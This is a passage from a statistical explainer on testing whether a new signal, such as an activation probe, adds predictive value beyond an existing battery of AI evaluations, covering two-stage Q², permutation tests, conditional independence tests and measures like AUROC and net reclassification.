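All four permutation tests were significant, with p-values of 0.004 or less, so gene expression and metabolites each seem to add predictive value to the other.

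The order matters because any predictive value the two sets share is counted towards the one that goes first. With ridge regression, metabolites had a Q² of 0.305 when they went first and 0.194 when they went second. A developer would naturally put the battery first because its scores already exist. Reversing the order would instead test whether the new signal could replace part of the battery.

The penalty used at stage one also affects the measured contribution of the second set. Ridge gave gene expression a Q² of 0.092, so the metabolites added 0.194. On the same data, the lasso gave gene expression 0.277, so the metabolites added only 0.102. A new signal's measured contribution to a battery of evaluations likewise depends on the model used for the battery.

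The 2018 article also compares nested cross-validation with a shortcut that uses cross-validation to choose the penalty but then takes predictions from a model fitted to all the rows. In a simulation with 100 cases, described in the article's preprint (Rodríguez-Girondo, Salo and colleagues, 2016), the shortcut gave the first set of predictors a Q² of 0.69, compared with 0.41 from the nested procedure.

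Overfitting at stage one can hide a real contribution at stage two. In the Finnish data, when the lasso was fitted with gene expression first, the shortcut raised the Q² for gene expression from 0.277 to 0.372 and cut the metabolites' added Q² from 0.102 to 0.012. The metabolites' p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.490. The bias can also inflate the second contribution. When ridge was fitted with metabolites first, the shortcut nearly doubled the added Q² for gene expression, from 0.071 to 0.137.

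### What Q² leaves out

Q² measures the spread of the predictions relative to the spread of the outcomes, not whether the predictions are right. The numerator of Q²(new | battery) contains only the stage-two predictions, p₂, so reversing the sign of every one would leave the result unchanged.

The reduction in squared error does check this. It is

1 − Σ(e − p₂)² / Σe²

and multiplying out the square gives

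2·Σ(e·p₂) / Σe² − Q²(new | battery)

The two measures agree only if Σ(e·p₂) equals Σp₂². This happens when the predictions are calibrated, meaning that a predicted residual of 2 goes with an actual residual of 2 on average. Suppose the squared residuals add up to 100:

| Stage-two predictions | Q²(new \| battery) | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, with squares adding up to 7 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
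| The same predictions, halved | 0.0175 | 0.0525 |
| Unrelated to the residuals, with squares adding up to 7 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Calibrated predictions with their signs reversed | 0.07 | −0.21 |

The reduction in squared error is negative when adding the signal makes predictions worse, but Q² is never negative, so a useless signal can only look neutral or helpful by that measure.

Q² can be positive even when the second set adds nothing, as simulations by Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues show. In one simulation, a single hidden factor determined the predictable part of the outcome. The first set had 1,000 features and the second had 100, and both contained the hidden factor, so the second set was redundant. Its added Q² still averaged 0.07 for ridge and 0.15 for the lasso with 50 cases, and 0.03 and 0.05 with 100 cases.

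There are two possible reasons for these positive values. Stage two fits some noise, which gives its predictions some spread. Stage one also shrinks its predictions, so the residuals still contain part of the hidden factor, which the second set can predict. Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues favour the second reason, because stage one did worse with fewer cases. In that case the second set does reduce the error, but a better model of the first set would have done the same. Reporting the reduction in squared error would have helped to separate the two reasons, because fitting noise increases the error.

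The Finnish result for gene expression with ridge, 0.071, happens to match the ridge average for a redundant set with 50 cases. The match doesn't mean that gene expression is redundant, because the Finnish study had 248 people and its permutation test compares the result with shuffled versions of the same data. But the size of the contribution is much less certain than its existence.

Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues repeated the Finnish analysis on random subsamples to check whether the estimates were stable. They describe the results with 100 people as similar to those from the full sample. For ridge with metabolites first, the added Q² was fairly close, at 0.121 instead of 0.071, but for the lasso it was 0.337 instead of 0.090. With 50 people it was 0.017 and no longer significant. A developer with a table of 50 or 100 models should expect similar swings.

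Shrinkage causes the opposite problem. Halving calibrated predictions removes three quarters of their Q² but only one quarter of the reduction in error. When Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues deliberately used a larger penalty, the metabolites' Q² fell from 0.305 to 0.090. Some of this drop probably comes from the narrower spread of the predictions, and Q² can't show how much accuracy was lost.

Shang and colleagues use a similar ratio to estimate how much of the variation in a trait is genetic. They choose a version of the lasso that shrinks coefficients less, because ordinary shrinkage would make the estimate too low. On simulated data with a true share of 46.7%, the estimate was 39.5% using out-of-fold predictions and 68.9% using predictions from a model fitted to all the rows.

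They also report a case where checking the error was essential. In a simulated genetic dataset of 300 people, they fitted the genetic predictor to everyone and then used it in a second regression, where its p-value was practically zero. But the finished model had an R² of −0.293 on new data, which is worse than guessing the average. With pre-validation, the R² on new data was 0.699.

### Why the combined figure is too high

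Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues connect their three measures with an approximate identity:

(1 − Q²(battery)) · (1 − Q²(new | battery)) ≈ 1 − Q²(both)

For ridge with metabolites first, the left side is 0.695 × 0.929 = 0.646. The combined Q² should therefore be about 0.354, but the published figure is 0.415. The published figures for the other three analyses are also higher than the identity implies, by 0.056 to 0.102.

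The gap comes mainly from a term that the identity omits. Multiplying out the numerator of Q²(both) gives

Σ(p₁ − ȳ)² + Σp₂² + 2·Σ(p₁ − ȳ)·p₂

The identity holds if the last sum is zero and the stage-one predictions are uncorrelated with their own residuals. A failure of the second condition alone can't explain the gap. As long as metabolites predict the outcomes better than the average does, the residuals vary less than the outcomes, so Σp₂² adds at most 0.071 to the 0.305. The total is then at most 0.376, and if all three figures come from the same run, the remaining 0.039 or more must come from the last sum. If the second condition holds, the last sum contributes 0.061, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 between the two stages' predictions.

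When the two sets overlap, p₁ and p₂ will tend to be somewhat correlated, because stage two uses gene expression without first subtracting what metabolites predict about it. Shrinkage adds to this correlation because it leaves part of the metabolites' signal in the residuals, which gene expression can then predict.

This extra spread raises Q² without improving accuracy. In the earlier example, the battery correlates at 0.6 with the outcome, and the new signal correlates at 0.5 with both the battery and the outcome. With unlimited data, the battery's Q² is 0.36. The covariance between the residuals and the new signal is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2, so p₂ is 0.2 times the signal. Its spread is 0.04, and twice its covariance with p₁ is 0.12, so Q²(both) is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.52. But the squared error falls only from 1 to 0.60, so the two stages predict 40% of the variation. Even the best linear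 combination predicts only 41.3%.

In this example, the identity gives exactly the right answer, 0.40. If the Finnish predictions were calibrated, 0.354 would also be the better estimate of what metabolites and gene expression predict together. The gain over metabolites alone would then be about 0.049, less than half the 0.110 implied by the published figures.

The combined Q² can also be too low. Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues say it can't fall below the Q² of the first set, which follows from the identity but not from the definition. Suppose the new signal is a suppressor that is uncorrelated with the outcome but has a correlation of 0.5 with the battery. Q²(both) is then 0.27, down from 0.36 for the battery alone, even though the share of variation that the two stages actually predict rises from 0.36 to 0.45.

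Some of the published simulation results are hard to explain even with the omitted term. In one simulation with a redundant second set, the three averages are 0.50, 0.01 and 0.72. If the first set predicted better than the average did, the combined figure could be at most about 0.69, even with perfectly correlated predictions and generous rounding. The table may contain an error.

The example also shows that the offset can reduce the measured gain. Fitting both predictors together would have raised R² by 0.053, but the two-stage procedure raised it by only 0.04. With one battery score and one new signal, the procedure recovers a fraction 1 − r₁₂² of the available gain, where r₁₂ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.7, about half the gain is lost. With unlimited data, a redundant signal still gains nothing, so the procedure errs toward understating a new signal's value. To measure the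 full gain, an analyst can either let the battery's coefficients change in stage two or subtract from the new signal the part that the battery predicts.

### One regression on everything

Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues also put metabolites and gene expression into one regression, which they call stacking. With ridge, the combined Q² was 0.150, or 0.168 after putting all the columns on the same scale. With the lasso, it was 0.250 before rescaling and 0.142 after. All four results are lower than the Q² of metabolites alone.

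Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues conclude that stacking is a bad strategy. It would struggle here because gene expression accounts for 98% of the columns. Ridge needs a large penalty to control the noise from so many columns, and the same penalty shrinks the coefficients of the metabolites. But a large penalty also narrows the range of the predictions, which by itself lowers Q², so the comparison probably exaggerates how much accuracy stacking loses. A developer combining a dozen evaluation scores with thousands of activations would face the same imbalance. A natural alternative is to give each set its own penalty, which Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues mention but did not test.

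### Yes-or-no outcomes

Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues designed their procedure for continuous outcomes, such as a model's failure rate. Many safety outcomes are yes-or-no, such as whether an answer was wrong. They say that Q²(new | battery) is hard to extend to yes-or-no outcomes because it relies on residuals, and that their permutation test would need major changes.

Boulesteix and Hothorn's offset already works for yes-or-no outcomes, and an analyst can combine it with out-of-fold predictions. In stage one, the analyst uses the battery to compute an out-of-fold log-odds of failure for each row. In stage two, the analyst fits a penalised logistic regression on the new signal, with those log-odds as a fixed offset. The analyst then compares the log loss of the out-of-fold predictions with and without the new signal. Log loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model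 gave to the observed outcome. Like squared error, it rises if the new signal makes the predictions worse.

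## What should a permutation test shuffle, and what does its p-value show?

A new signal can reduce the out-of-fold error by luck. In a permutation test, the analyst repeatedly shuffles part of the data so that the signal can no longer help, reruns the analysis each time, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the real one. Deciding what to shuffle is the hard part, because each choice tests a different null hypothesis.

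Suppose a developer has the following data on six models:

| Model | Battery score | New signal | Failures per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 1 | 2 |
| B | Low | 3 | 3 |
| C | Low | 2 | 4 |
| D | High | 5 | 12 |
| E | High | 6 | 13 |
| F | High | 4 | 14 |

The signal is higher for models that fail more, but only because it tracks the battery score. Among models with the same battery score, it does not help predict failure, because it rises slightly with the failure rate in the low-scoring group and falls by the same amount in the high-scoring group.

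One simple way to measure how closely the signal goes with failures is to multiply the two values in each row and add up the products, which gives 213. Six values can be ordered in 720 ways, few enough to try them all. The counts below include the original order.

| What the analyst shuffles | Null hypothesis | Shuffles that reach 213 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Neither the battery nor the signal is related to the outcome | 23 of 720 | 0.03 |
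| New signal | The signal is unrelated to the battery and the outcome | 23 of 720 | 0.03 |
| Residuals from the battery's predictions | The signal is unrelated to the battery's errors | 416 of 720 | 0.58 |
| New signal, only among models with the same battery score | The signal is unrelated to the outcome once the battery score is known | 23 of 36 | 0.64 |

Shuffling the outcomes and shuffling the signal give the same p-value here because the sum of products doesn't use the battery's results. Only 36 of the 720 orders pair the three largest signal values with the three highest failure rates, and no other order reaches 213. The small p-value is evidence that the signal is associated with failures, but not that it adds predictive value. A developer who took it as evidence of added value would buy a signal that duplicates the battery.

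These two schemes violate *exchangeability*. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) describes exchangeability as the condition that shuffling leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged if the null hypothesis is true. Its example is a test for differences between men and women that allows for age. Even if sex makes no difference, a young person's measurement and an old person's are not interchangeable. Similarly, even if the new signal is useless, the outcomes of models A and D are not interchangeable, because the battery still predicts them.

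A statistic that adjusts for the battery is less likely to make a signal look useful when it adds nothing to the battery. In a regression of failures on both predictors, the signal's coefficient in the table above is exactly zero, so the signal would not look useful under any shuffling scheme. But the choice of scheme still matters, because the size of a chance gain depends on how well the battery predicts the outcomes. In the earlier example with 53 rows, a random column adds about 0.013 to the battery's in-sample R². If the outcomes are shuffled, the battery predicts almost nothing, and the same column adds about 0.019. The analyst would then compare the real gain with shuffled gains that are too large, and would miss some useful signals.

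Shuffling the signal tends to err in the other direction. Höfling and Tibshirani use this scheme for pre-validation, shuffling the rows of the gene data while keeping each patient's outcome and clinical predictors in place. False positive rates in their simulations were close to the intended levels, but the gene data were unrelated to the clinical predictors in both the simulations and their theory. If the first-stage regression has shrunk the battery's contribution too far, a signal that overlaps with the battery can recover some of that lost contribution, but a shuffled signal can't, so the real gain will exceed the shuffled gains too often.

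### Shuffling the residuals

David Freedman and David Lane proposed the third scheme in 1983. The analyst predicts the outcomes from the battery, shuffles the residuals, adds them back to the predictions to make new outcomes, and refits the regression on the battery and the signal. Each row keeps its own battery score, signal and prediction, so the shuffle preserves the battery's relationship with both the signal and the outcome.

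*Permutation tests for experimental data* gives an example that also has six rows, each one a session of a game in which players made claims for money. When the average claim was regressed on the size of a penalty, 150 of the 720 possible orders gave a result at least as extreme as the real one, for a p-value of 0.21. But players had played an earlier round with a different penalty, and their habits carried over. With the earlier claims as a baseline, the p-value fell to 0.049 (35 of 720 residual shuffles). Allowing for a baseline can therefore also reveal a relationship, by removing noise.

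The difference between 0.049 and 0.05 is too small to rely on there, because residuals are only approximately exchangeable. In the table of six models, the battery predicts 3 failures for the low group and 13 for the high group, which leaves residuals of −1, 0 and 1 in each. Because the residuals must add up to zero within each group, two from the same group have a correlation of −0.5 if the true errors are independent and equally variable, while two from different groups are uncorrelated. Shuffling mixes these two kinds of pair. The problem shrinks as the number of rows grows relative to the number of fitted coefficients.

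Winkler and colleagues compared this scheme with several others in 768 simulated settings, each with 12 to 96 rows and a true null hypothesis. This scheme and one they call the Smith procedure most often came closest to the intended 5% false positive rate. The Smith procedure subtracts the battery's prediction of the signal from the signal itself and shuffles the remainder. A scheme that shuffled the residuals but left the baseline out of the refit generally failed to control false positives.

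Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues adapt residual shuffling to their two-stage procedure:

1. Run both stages on the real data, keeping the battery's predictions p₁, their residuals e and the observed Q²(new | battery).
2. Shuffle e and add it to p₁ to make new outcomes, y\*.
3. Run both stages again from the start, with y\* in place of y, and record the new Q².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 M times, and find how often the shuffled Q² is at least as large as the observed one.

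In step 3, stage one has to predict y\* from scratch. Giving the shuffled residuals straight to stage two would save time, but the shuffled Q² values would be too low and a redundant signal would look significant. The real residuals still contain part of what the battery could have predicted, which a redundant signal can pick up, while the shuffled residuals contain none of this because their order is random. When stage one is rerun on y\*, it makes similar mistakes again and leaves a similar remainder for stage two, so imperfect first-stage predictions affect the real and shuffled analyses similarly.

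The same applies to every other choice the analyst makes. If the analyst used the inner loop to select the layer for a probe, they have to repeat that selection after each shuffle.

### Why the p-value is never zero

Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues calculate the p-value as b/M, where b of the M shuffles have a larger Q² than the real data. If none do, the p-value is zero, which would mean that luck could never produce such a gain. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why this is wrong and how to correct it in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*.

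If the null hypothesis is true and shuffling is legitimate, the real result is just one more draw from the same distribution as the M shuffled ones. It is equally likely to rank first, second or anywhere down to last, so b takes each value from 0 to M with probability 1/(M + 1). The probability of a b as low as the observed one is therefore

p = (b + 1) / (M + 1)

with ties counted in b. This amounts to including the real data as one of the shuffles. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact, including that the shuffles are all effectively different from one another and from the original order. Most software draws shuffles at random and may repeat some, in which case the formula gives a p-value that is slightly too high.

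The correction is small for a single test. An analyst who rejects the null hypothesis whenever b/M is at most 0.05 will have a false positive rate of 5.5% with 200 shuffles and 5.1% with 1,000. In the Finnish study, which used 1,000 shuffles, the p-value of 0.004 becomes 5/1,001, or 0.005. If the shuffled data differ from the real data in some way besides the effect under test, the corrected p-value still doesn't test for that effect alone.

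A permutation p-value still depends on the choice of statistic and on how the analyst divides the rows into folds. Over 100 random divisions of the breast cancer data, Höfling and Tibshirani's permutation test gave p-values below 0.05 for 62 divisions when the statistic was the gene predictor's z-score (its coefficient divided by its standard error), but for only 21 when it was the improvement in the model's fit. A developer who tried a few combinations of division and statistic could easily find a significant result. It's better to fix the statistic beforehand and average it over many divisions, for both the real data and every shuffle.

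### How the test did in simulations

Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues ran the test in the simulations in which redundant sets had a positive Q², with 500 datasets per setting and 200 shuffles per dataset. Some settings had 4,000 features in the first set instead of 1,000. When the second set is redundant, a test at the 5% level should reject the null hypothesis in about 5% of datasets. With 500 datasets, an observed rejection rate between about 3% and 7% is consistent with that.

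Ridge regression passed, with rejection rates between 4.4% and 6.8% in all 12 settings. The lasso did not. These are the rates for 100 cases in two of the scenarios:

| Hidden factors that determine the outcome | Features in the first set | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| One | 4,000 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Four | 1,000 | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| Four | 4,000 | 4.4% | 36.0% |

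The lasso assumes that only a few features matter. In the scenario with four hidden factors, the true relationship was spread thinly over many features, so the lasso kept some of them and missed much of the rest. The part it missed stayed in the residuals. Because the second set overlapped with the first, it could predict some of that part. Shuffling moved the residuals to different rows, where nothing could predict them. The real Q² was therefore higher than the shuffled ones, even though the second set had no information of its own.

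Rerunning both stages doesn't prevent this. It reproduces the errors that stage one makes when the truth resembles stage one's own predictions, and the lasso is designed to predict from a few features. Anything the lasso can't represent is missing from p₁, and therefore from every y\*.

Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues describe the lasso's performance with one hidden factor as good, but with 4,000 features its false positive rate was nearly three times what it should have been. So the lasso can produce too many false positives when the battery is very large, even if the truth is fairly sparse.

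Ridge did well here because its assumption of many small effects suited the simulated data. It would fail in other cases. Suppose that failures are common at both extremes of a battery score and rare in the middle, and that a new signal measures the distance from the middle. A linear regression on the battery score would show no relationship, so the signal would appear to add a lot of predictive value, even though squaring the centred battery score would give the same information. A significant result therefore means only that the signal improved on this particular model of the battery. Before adopting the signal, a developer should try a more flexible model of its existing scores and check whether the signal still improves predictions.

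The test can also miss a real contribution. In one simulated scenario, the second set had a hidden factor of its own that affected the outcome. The test detected this contribution in 24% of datasets with 50 cases and 71% with 100 when it used ridge, and in 11% and 48% when it used the lasso. An insignificant result from 50 models would therefore be weak evidence that a new signal adds nothing.

Power also depends on how hard it is to predict the outcome from the first set. In another scenario, the second set contributed just as much, but the first set was linked to the outcome through a factor that was much harder to learn. Ridge detected the second set's contribution in 18% of datasets with 50 cases and 19% of those with 100, so doubling the sample barely helped. Variation in the outcome that the battery fails to predict acts as noise when the analyst tests the new signal.

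### Yes-or-no outcomes

Residual shuffling doesn't work when the outcome is whether a single answer failed. If an answer with a predicted failure probability of 0.1 fails and one with a probability of 0.8 doesn't, their residuals are 0.9 and −0.8. Swapping the residuals gives the first answer an outcome of −0.7 and the second an outcome of 1.7, but the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1. Rounding to those values wouldn't solve the problem, because the residuals also have different distributions, with variances of 0.09 and 0.16, so they aren't exchangeable.

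The analyst can instead simulate the outcomes, using the battery to predict each answer's probability of failure and then drawing a new outcome, 0 or 1, with that probability. The new outcomes depend on the battery, and the signal has no influence on them beyond its overlap with the battery. The analyst reruns both stages on each simulated set of outcomes and computes the p-value with the same formula, which Phipson and Smyth derive for simulated data as well as for shuffles. The test relies on the predicted probabilities being right, so a misspecified battery model causes the same problem as before.

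The other alternative is the fourth scheme in the table, which shuffles only among cases with similar baseline scores. *Permutation tests for experimental data* illustrates it with 256 people who each chose between a safe and a risky lottery. The analysts tested whether the lottery's type of risk affected the choice, with gender and payoff size as nuisance variables. They shuffled the type of risk within each of the four groups formed by those two variables. None of 999,999 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one, so the corrected p-value is one in a million.

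A battery with a dozen scores has far too many combinations to form groups this way. For yes-or-no outcomes, the analyst can instead group answers by their predicted probability of failure. If the predictions are correct and the signal adds nothing, two answers with the same probability are equally likely to fail regardless of their signals, so the analyst can swap their outcomes. Swapping outcomes also keeps each answer's signal together with its battery scores.

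The groups have to be narrow, because a redundant signal can look useful within a wide one. For example, if a group contains equal numbers of answers with predicted probabilities of 10% and 30%, a signal that merely separates these two kinds of answer has an AUROC of 0.66 within the group. But narrow groups allow fewer ways to shuffle. Splitting the six models above into three pairs would allow only eight arrangements, so the p-value could never be lower than 0.125. A large evaluation has enough answers to fill narrow groups, but a table of 53 models is too small.

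All these schemes treat rows as independent. With related rows, the analyst has to shuffle within or between whole groups instead.

### Why every test needs an assumption

Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once you know the third, neither helps predict the other. The null hypothesis that a signal adds nothing to the battery in any form means that the signal and the outcome are conditionally independent given the battery's results. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that when all the variables are continuous, a useful test of this hypothesis requires further assumptions. Without them, any test with a false positive rate of at most 5% for every distribution in which the null hypothesis is true also rejects it at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which it's false.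 This holds at any sample size, so such a test is no better than rejecting at random one time in 20.

The proof works by hiding the signal inside the battery score. Suppose a signal adds predictive value, and one row has a battery score of 0.62 and a signal of 0.85. Change the battery score to 0.6200000085, and do the same in every other row. The battery score now contains the signal in its last digits, so the signal adds nothing and the null hypothesis is true. Yet the two datasets are almost identical, so a test that usually rejects the null hypothesis for the first will usually, and wrongly, reject it for the second.

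An analyst can reasonably assume that no real evaluation has information hidden in its tenth decimal place. The theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Residual shuffling assumes that the first-stage model can learn how the battery relates to the outcome. The lasso couldn't learn this relationship, which led to the 36% result.

Shah and Peters note an exception for a battery with only a few possible values. The analyst can then test for a relationship within each value and combine the results, as in the table with low and high scores. The difficulty also disappears if the analyst knows exactly how the signal is distributed for given battery scores and can draw new signals from that distribution, but analysts rarely know this.

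### Modelling the signal as well

Shah and Peters propose a test that needs no shuffling and puts its assumptions where an analyst can check them. It is called the *generalised covariance measure* (GCM):

1. Predict the outcome from the battery and take the residuals.
2. Predict the new signal from the battery and take those residuals too.
3. Multiply the two residuals in each row, to get R.
4. Compute T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R), where n is the number of rows, and compare it with a standard normal distribution.

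If the signal adds nothing, the part of it that the battery can't predict should be unrelated to the battery's errors, so the products should average zero. For the six models above, the products are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and −1, and T is zero. Any regression method works for the first two steps, including one for yes-or-no outcomes, where the residual is the outcome minus the predicted probability.

The main condition is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Both errors have to approach zero as the sample grows, but an accurate model of the signal can compensate for a model of the outcome whose error shrinks more slowly. Residual shuffling models only the outcome, so it can't compensate in this way. The guarantee is for large samples, so someone with 20 categories of failure can't rely on it much.

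The GCM can miss a signal whose effect isn't roughly linear. If failures become more likely as a probe's output moves away from zero in either direction, positive and negative products cancel out. The GCM also needs a separate regression for every column of the new data, which is impractical for thousands of activations. *Algorithm-agnostic significance testing in supervised learning with multimodal data* (Kook and Lundborg, 2024) therefore recommends a second test for such cases, the *projected covariance measure* (PCM). The PCM splits the rows in half. On one half, the analyst fits one model with the new data and one without, to learn how the new data change the prediction. This change is a single number for each row, however many columns the new data have. On the other half, the analyst tests whether that number is related to the outcome after allowing for the battery, much as in the GCM.

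Splitting the data reduces power and makes the result depend on the split, so Kook and Lundborg average the test statistic over five to ten splits. They applied the PCM to 360 liver cancer patients with three kinds of molecular data, two of which had more than 15,000 columns each. DNA methylation (chemical marks on the DNA) helped predict death beyond the other two kinds, with a p-value of 0.014 using random forests and 0.002 using the lasso. For the other two, the p-values were between 0.04 and 0.18, and neither was significant after a correction for testing three hypotheses. With so few patients and so many columns, the lack of significance doesn't show that those two are redundant.

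Their largest example shows the opposite danger, a tiny p-value for a very weak relationship. Using 181,342 chest X-rays, they tested whether a patient's recorded race helps predict a doctor's finding of fluid around the lungs when a model already has the X-ray, age and sex. The GCM gave a p-value of about one in a million, but the correlations between the two sets of residuals were below 0.015, or about 0.02% of the remaining variance. The PCM's p-value was far smaller still, probably because most of the relationship is non-linear. With thousands of answers per model, a developer can also get a tiny p-value for a gain too small to change any decision. The p-value measures how hard it is to attribute a gain to chance, so the size of the gain needs a separate estimate.

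### Testing 20 candidate signals

Developers rarely test just one new signal. If 20 useless signals each have a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Correlation between the signals usually lowers this probability, but it stays well above 5% unless the signals are nearly identical.

Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 signals and a threshold of 0.05, each signal needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. A permutation p-value from M shuffles can't be lower than 1/(M + 1), so each test needs at least 399 shuffles. With only 200, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.005, and no signal could pass.

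The uncorrected formula b/M does much more harm when many signals are tested than in a single test. With 200 shuffles, a useless signal has a 1 in 201 chance of a p-value of zero, so the chance that at least one of 20 useless signals has a p-value of zero is about 10%. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Around 30 useless genes would have a p-value of zero and, because zero passes any threshold, would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing.

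Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's but gives the same protection. The analyst multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of tests, the next lowest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Kook and Lundborg used it when testing whether ten gene mutations affect how 472 cancer cell lines respond to a drug. With the PCM, two of the ten had p-values below 0.05 before the correction and one did afterwards. That mutation is in the gene whose protein the drug was designed to block, so the result is almost certainly real.

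The same data show the risk of screening candidates before testing them. Earlier analyses had kept only the 466 mutations, out of 1,638, that were correlated with the drug response in these cell lines. When Kook and Lundborg did the same, all ten mutations had PCM p-values below 0.03. Without the screening, eight of them were above 0.05. Some of the change may come from adjusting for many more mutations, but the screening also selects features using the full dataset, which can produce false positives by itself. A developer who tries 200 probes, keeps the best 20 and corrects only for those 20 makes the same mistake.

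Residual shuffling allows a better correction, which Winkler and colleagues describe for brain images with thousands of points. For each shuffle, the analyst computes the gain for all 20 signals and records only the largest. A signal's corrected p-value is (b + 1)/(M + 1), where b is now the number of shuffles in which the largest gain was at least as big as that signal's real gain. This method accounts for correlations between signals, so the correction for 20 near-copies of one probe is only slightly stricter than for a single probe. It also works with 200 shuffles, and because all the signals share the same shuffled outcomes, the analyst reruns stage one only once per shuffle. The signals' gains should vary by similar amounts under the null hypothesis. If one signal is a large set of activations with very noisy gains, it will often have the largest gain in a shuffle, which makes the other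 19 harder to detect.

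## Which measure of improvement should be tested, and how large must it be?

Common measures of improvement differ most when failures are rare. Suppose 10,000 interactions include 50 failures, and staff review every interaction that sets off an alarm. The baseline battery catches 30 failures and raises 200 false alarms. Adding the new signal increases the number of failures caught to 36, with the same number of false alarms.

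To keep the arithmetic simple, we take each interaction's predicted probability to be the failure rate in its group. With the battery alone, this probability is 13% for interactions with an alarm and 0.2% for the rest.

| Measure | Battery | Battery and signal |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.074 | 0.106 |
| Brier score | 0.00460 | 0.00445 |
| Log loss | 0.0233 | 0.0206 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Detection rate at a 2% false-alarm rate | 60% | 72% |
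| Net reclassification index | – | 0.12 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. When failures are rare, even uninformative predictions can score close to zero, the perfect score. If 0.5% of interactions fail, predicting 0.5% for every interaction scores 0.004975 but doesn't help identify which ones will fail. R² puts the same squared error on a more readable scale, where that constant prediction gets 0 and perfect predictions get 1.

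Log loss depends more than squared error on errors at very low predicted probabilities. Raising a failure's predicted probability from 0.1% to 1% cuts its log loss by 2.3 but its squared error by only 0.018. Raising it from 10% to 20% cuts log loss by 0.69 and squared error by 0.17. If staff review everything above 2%, neither change affects what they review. A single case can also have a large effect on log loss. One failure with a predicted probability of one in a million would contribute 13.8, or about 6% of the battery's total log loss over 10,000 interactions.

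The AUROC depends only on how the predictions rank the interactions. Suppose a signal moves six of the 50 failures from a rank where 5% of non-failures score higher to one where only 1% do. Staff who accept a 2% false-alarm rate catch six more failures, but the AUROC rises by only 0.005. If the six failures instead move from a rank where 90% of non-failures score higher to one where 50% do, the AUROC rises by 0.048, but staff still catch none of the six. An activation probe can therefore have a high AUROC and still detect few failures at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

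The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate measures what those staff care about, but it is noisy because it depends on a few failures near the cut-off. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than detections. Here, a 2% rate produces more than five false alarms for every failure caught.

The *net reclassification index* (NRI), which the statistician Michael Pencina and colleagues introduced in 2008, measures movement between risk categories. With two categories, it is the net share of failures that move above the threshold plus the net share of non-failures that move below it. In the example, a net six of 50 failures move up and the number of false alarms stays the same, so the NRI is 0.12. The index does not adjust for how much non-failures outnumber failures. If the signal had also caused 500 more false alarms, the index would still be positive, at about 0.07, despite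 83 extra false alarms for each extra failure caught.

### Why the usual AUROC test misses real gains

Medical researchers often tested a new marker twice, first checking whether its regression coefficient differed from zero and then whether adding the marker raised the AUROC. The two results often disagreed. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) cites a heart disease study in which a marker of inflammation had a p-value of 0.03 in the regression, but the rise in AUROC from 0.773 to 0.783 was not significant. In a prostate cancer study, the p-values for body mass index were 0.001 in the regression and 0.6 for the change in AUROC.

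The second test was usually DeLong's, which divides the difference between two AUROCs by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Vickers and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 500 patients for each of many settings. When the new marker was useless, DeLong's test gave at most 0.6% false positives instead of the intended 5%. It also had low power. In one setting where both the baseline predictor and the new marker were useful, tests of the regression coefficient detected the marker in about 90% of datasets and DeLong's test in 36%. When the baseline predictor was useless, DeLong's test detected the same marker in 58%, so the test loses power as the existing predictors improve.

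*Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models* (Seshan, Gonen and Begg, 2011) gives two reasons why DeLong's test is unreliable for checking whether adding a marker to a regression model improves its AUROC. The test's standard error assumes that patients' scores are independent, but the scores come from a regression fitted to all the patients. The test also assumes that a useless marker lowers the AUROC as often as it raises it, but the regression picks the sign of the coefficient that fits the sample, so the AUROC usually rises. In one simulation with a useless marker, the test statistic had a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.23 instead of 0 and 1, and doubling the sample did not correct this.

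Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012), in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*, found that the DeLong test statistic isn't normally distributed when the new predictor is useless. They advise testing only whether the new predictor is associated with the outcome, given the existing ones. If it is, the analyst should estimate the change in AUROC with a confidence interval.

Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, defend the AUROC. DeLong's test is for comparing two fixed models on new data, and its false positive rate was between 4.4% and 5.4% when they simulated that case. They also found that the regression tests can produce too many false positives in small samples. With 15 existing markers, one useless new marker, and 30 patients with the disease and 60 without, the false positive rate was 10.3% for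 the likelihood ratio test and 7.8% for the Wald test (the coefficient divided by its standard error). An evaluation with thousands of answers but only 30 failures could have the same problem.

The two kinds of test are not interchangeable even on new data. DeLong's test checks whether two particular fitted models predict equally well, whereas a coefficient test checks whether the signal contains any additional information. A useless signal will still get a small random coefficient, which adds noise to the predictions and makes the larger model slightly worse. Seshan and colleagues found rejection rates of up to 9% on separate validation data when the new marker was useless, and in many of these cases adding the marker had presumably made predictions worse.

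### One test, then an estimate

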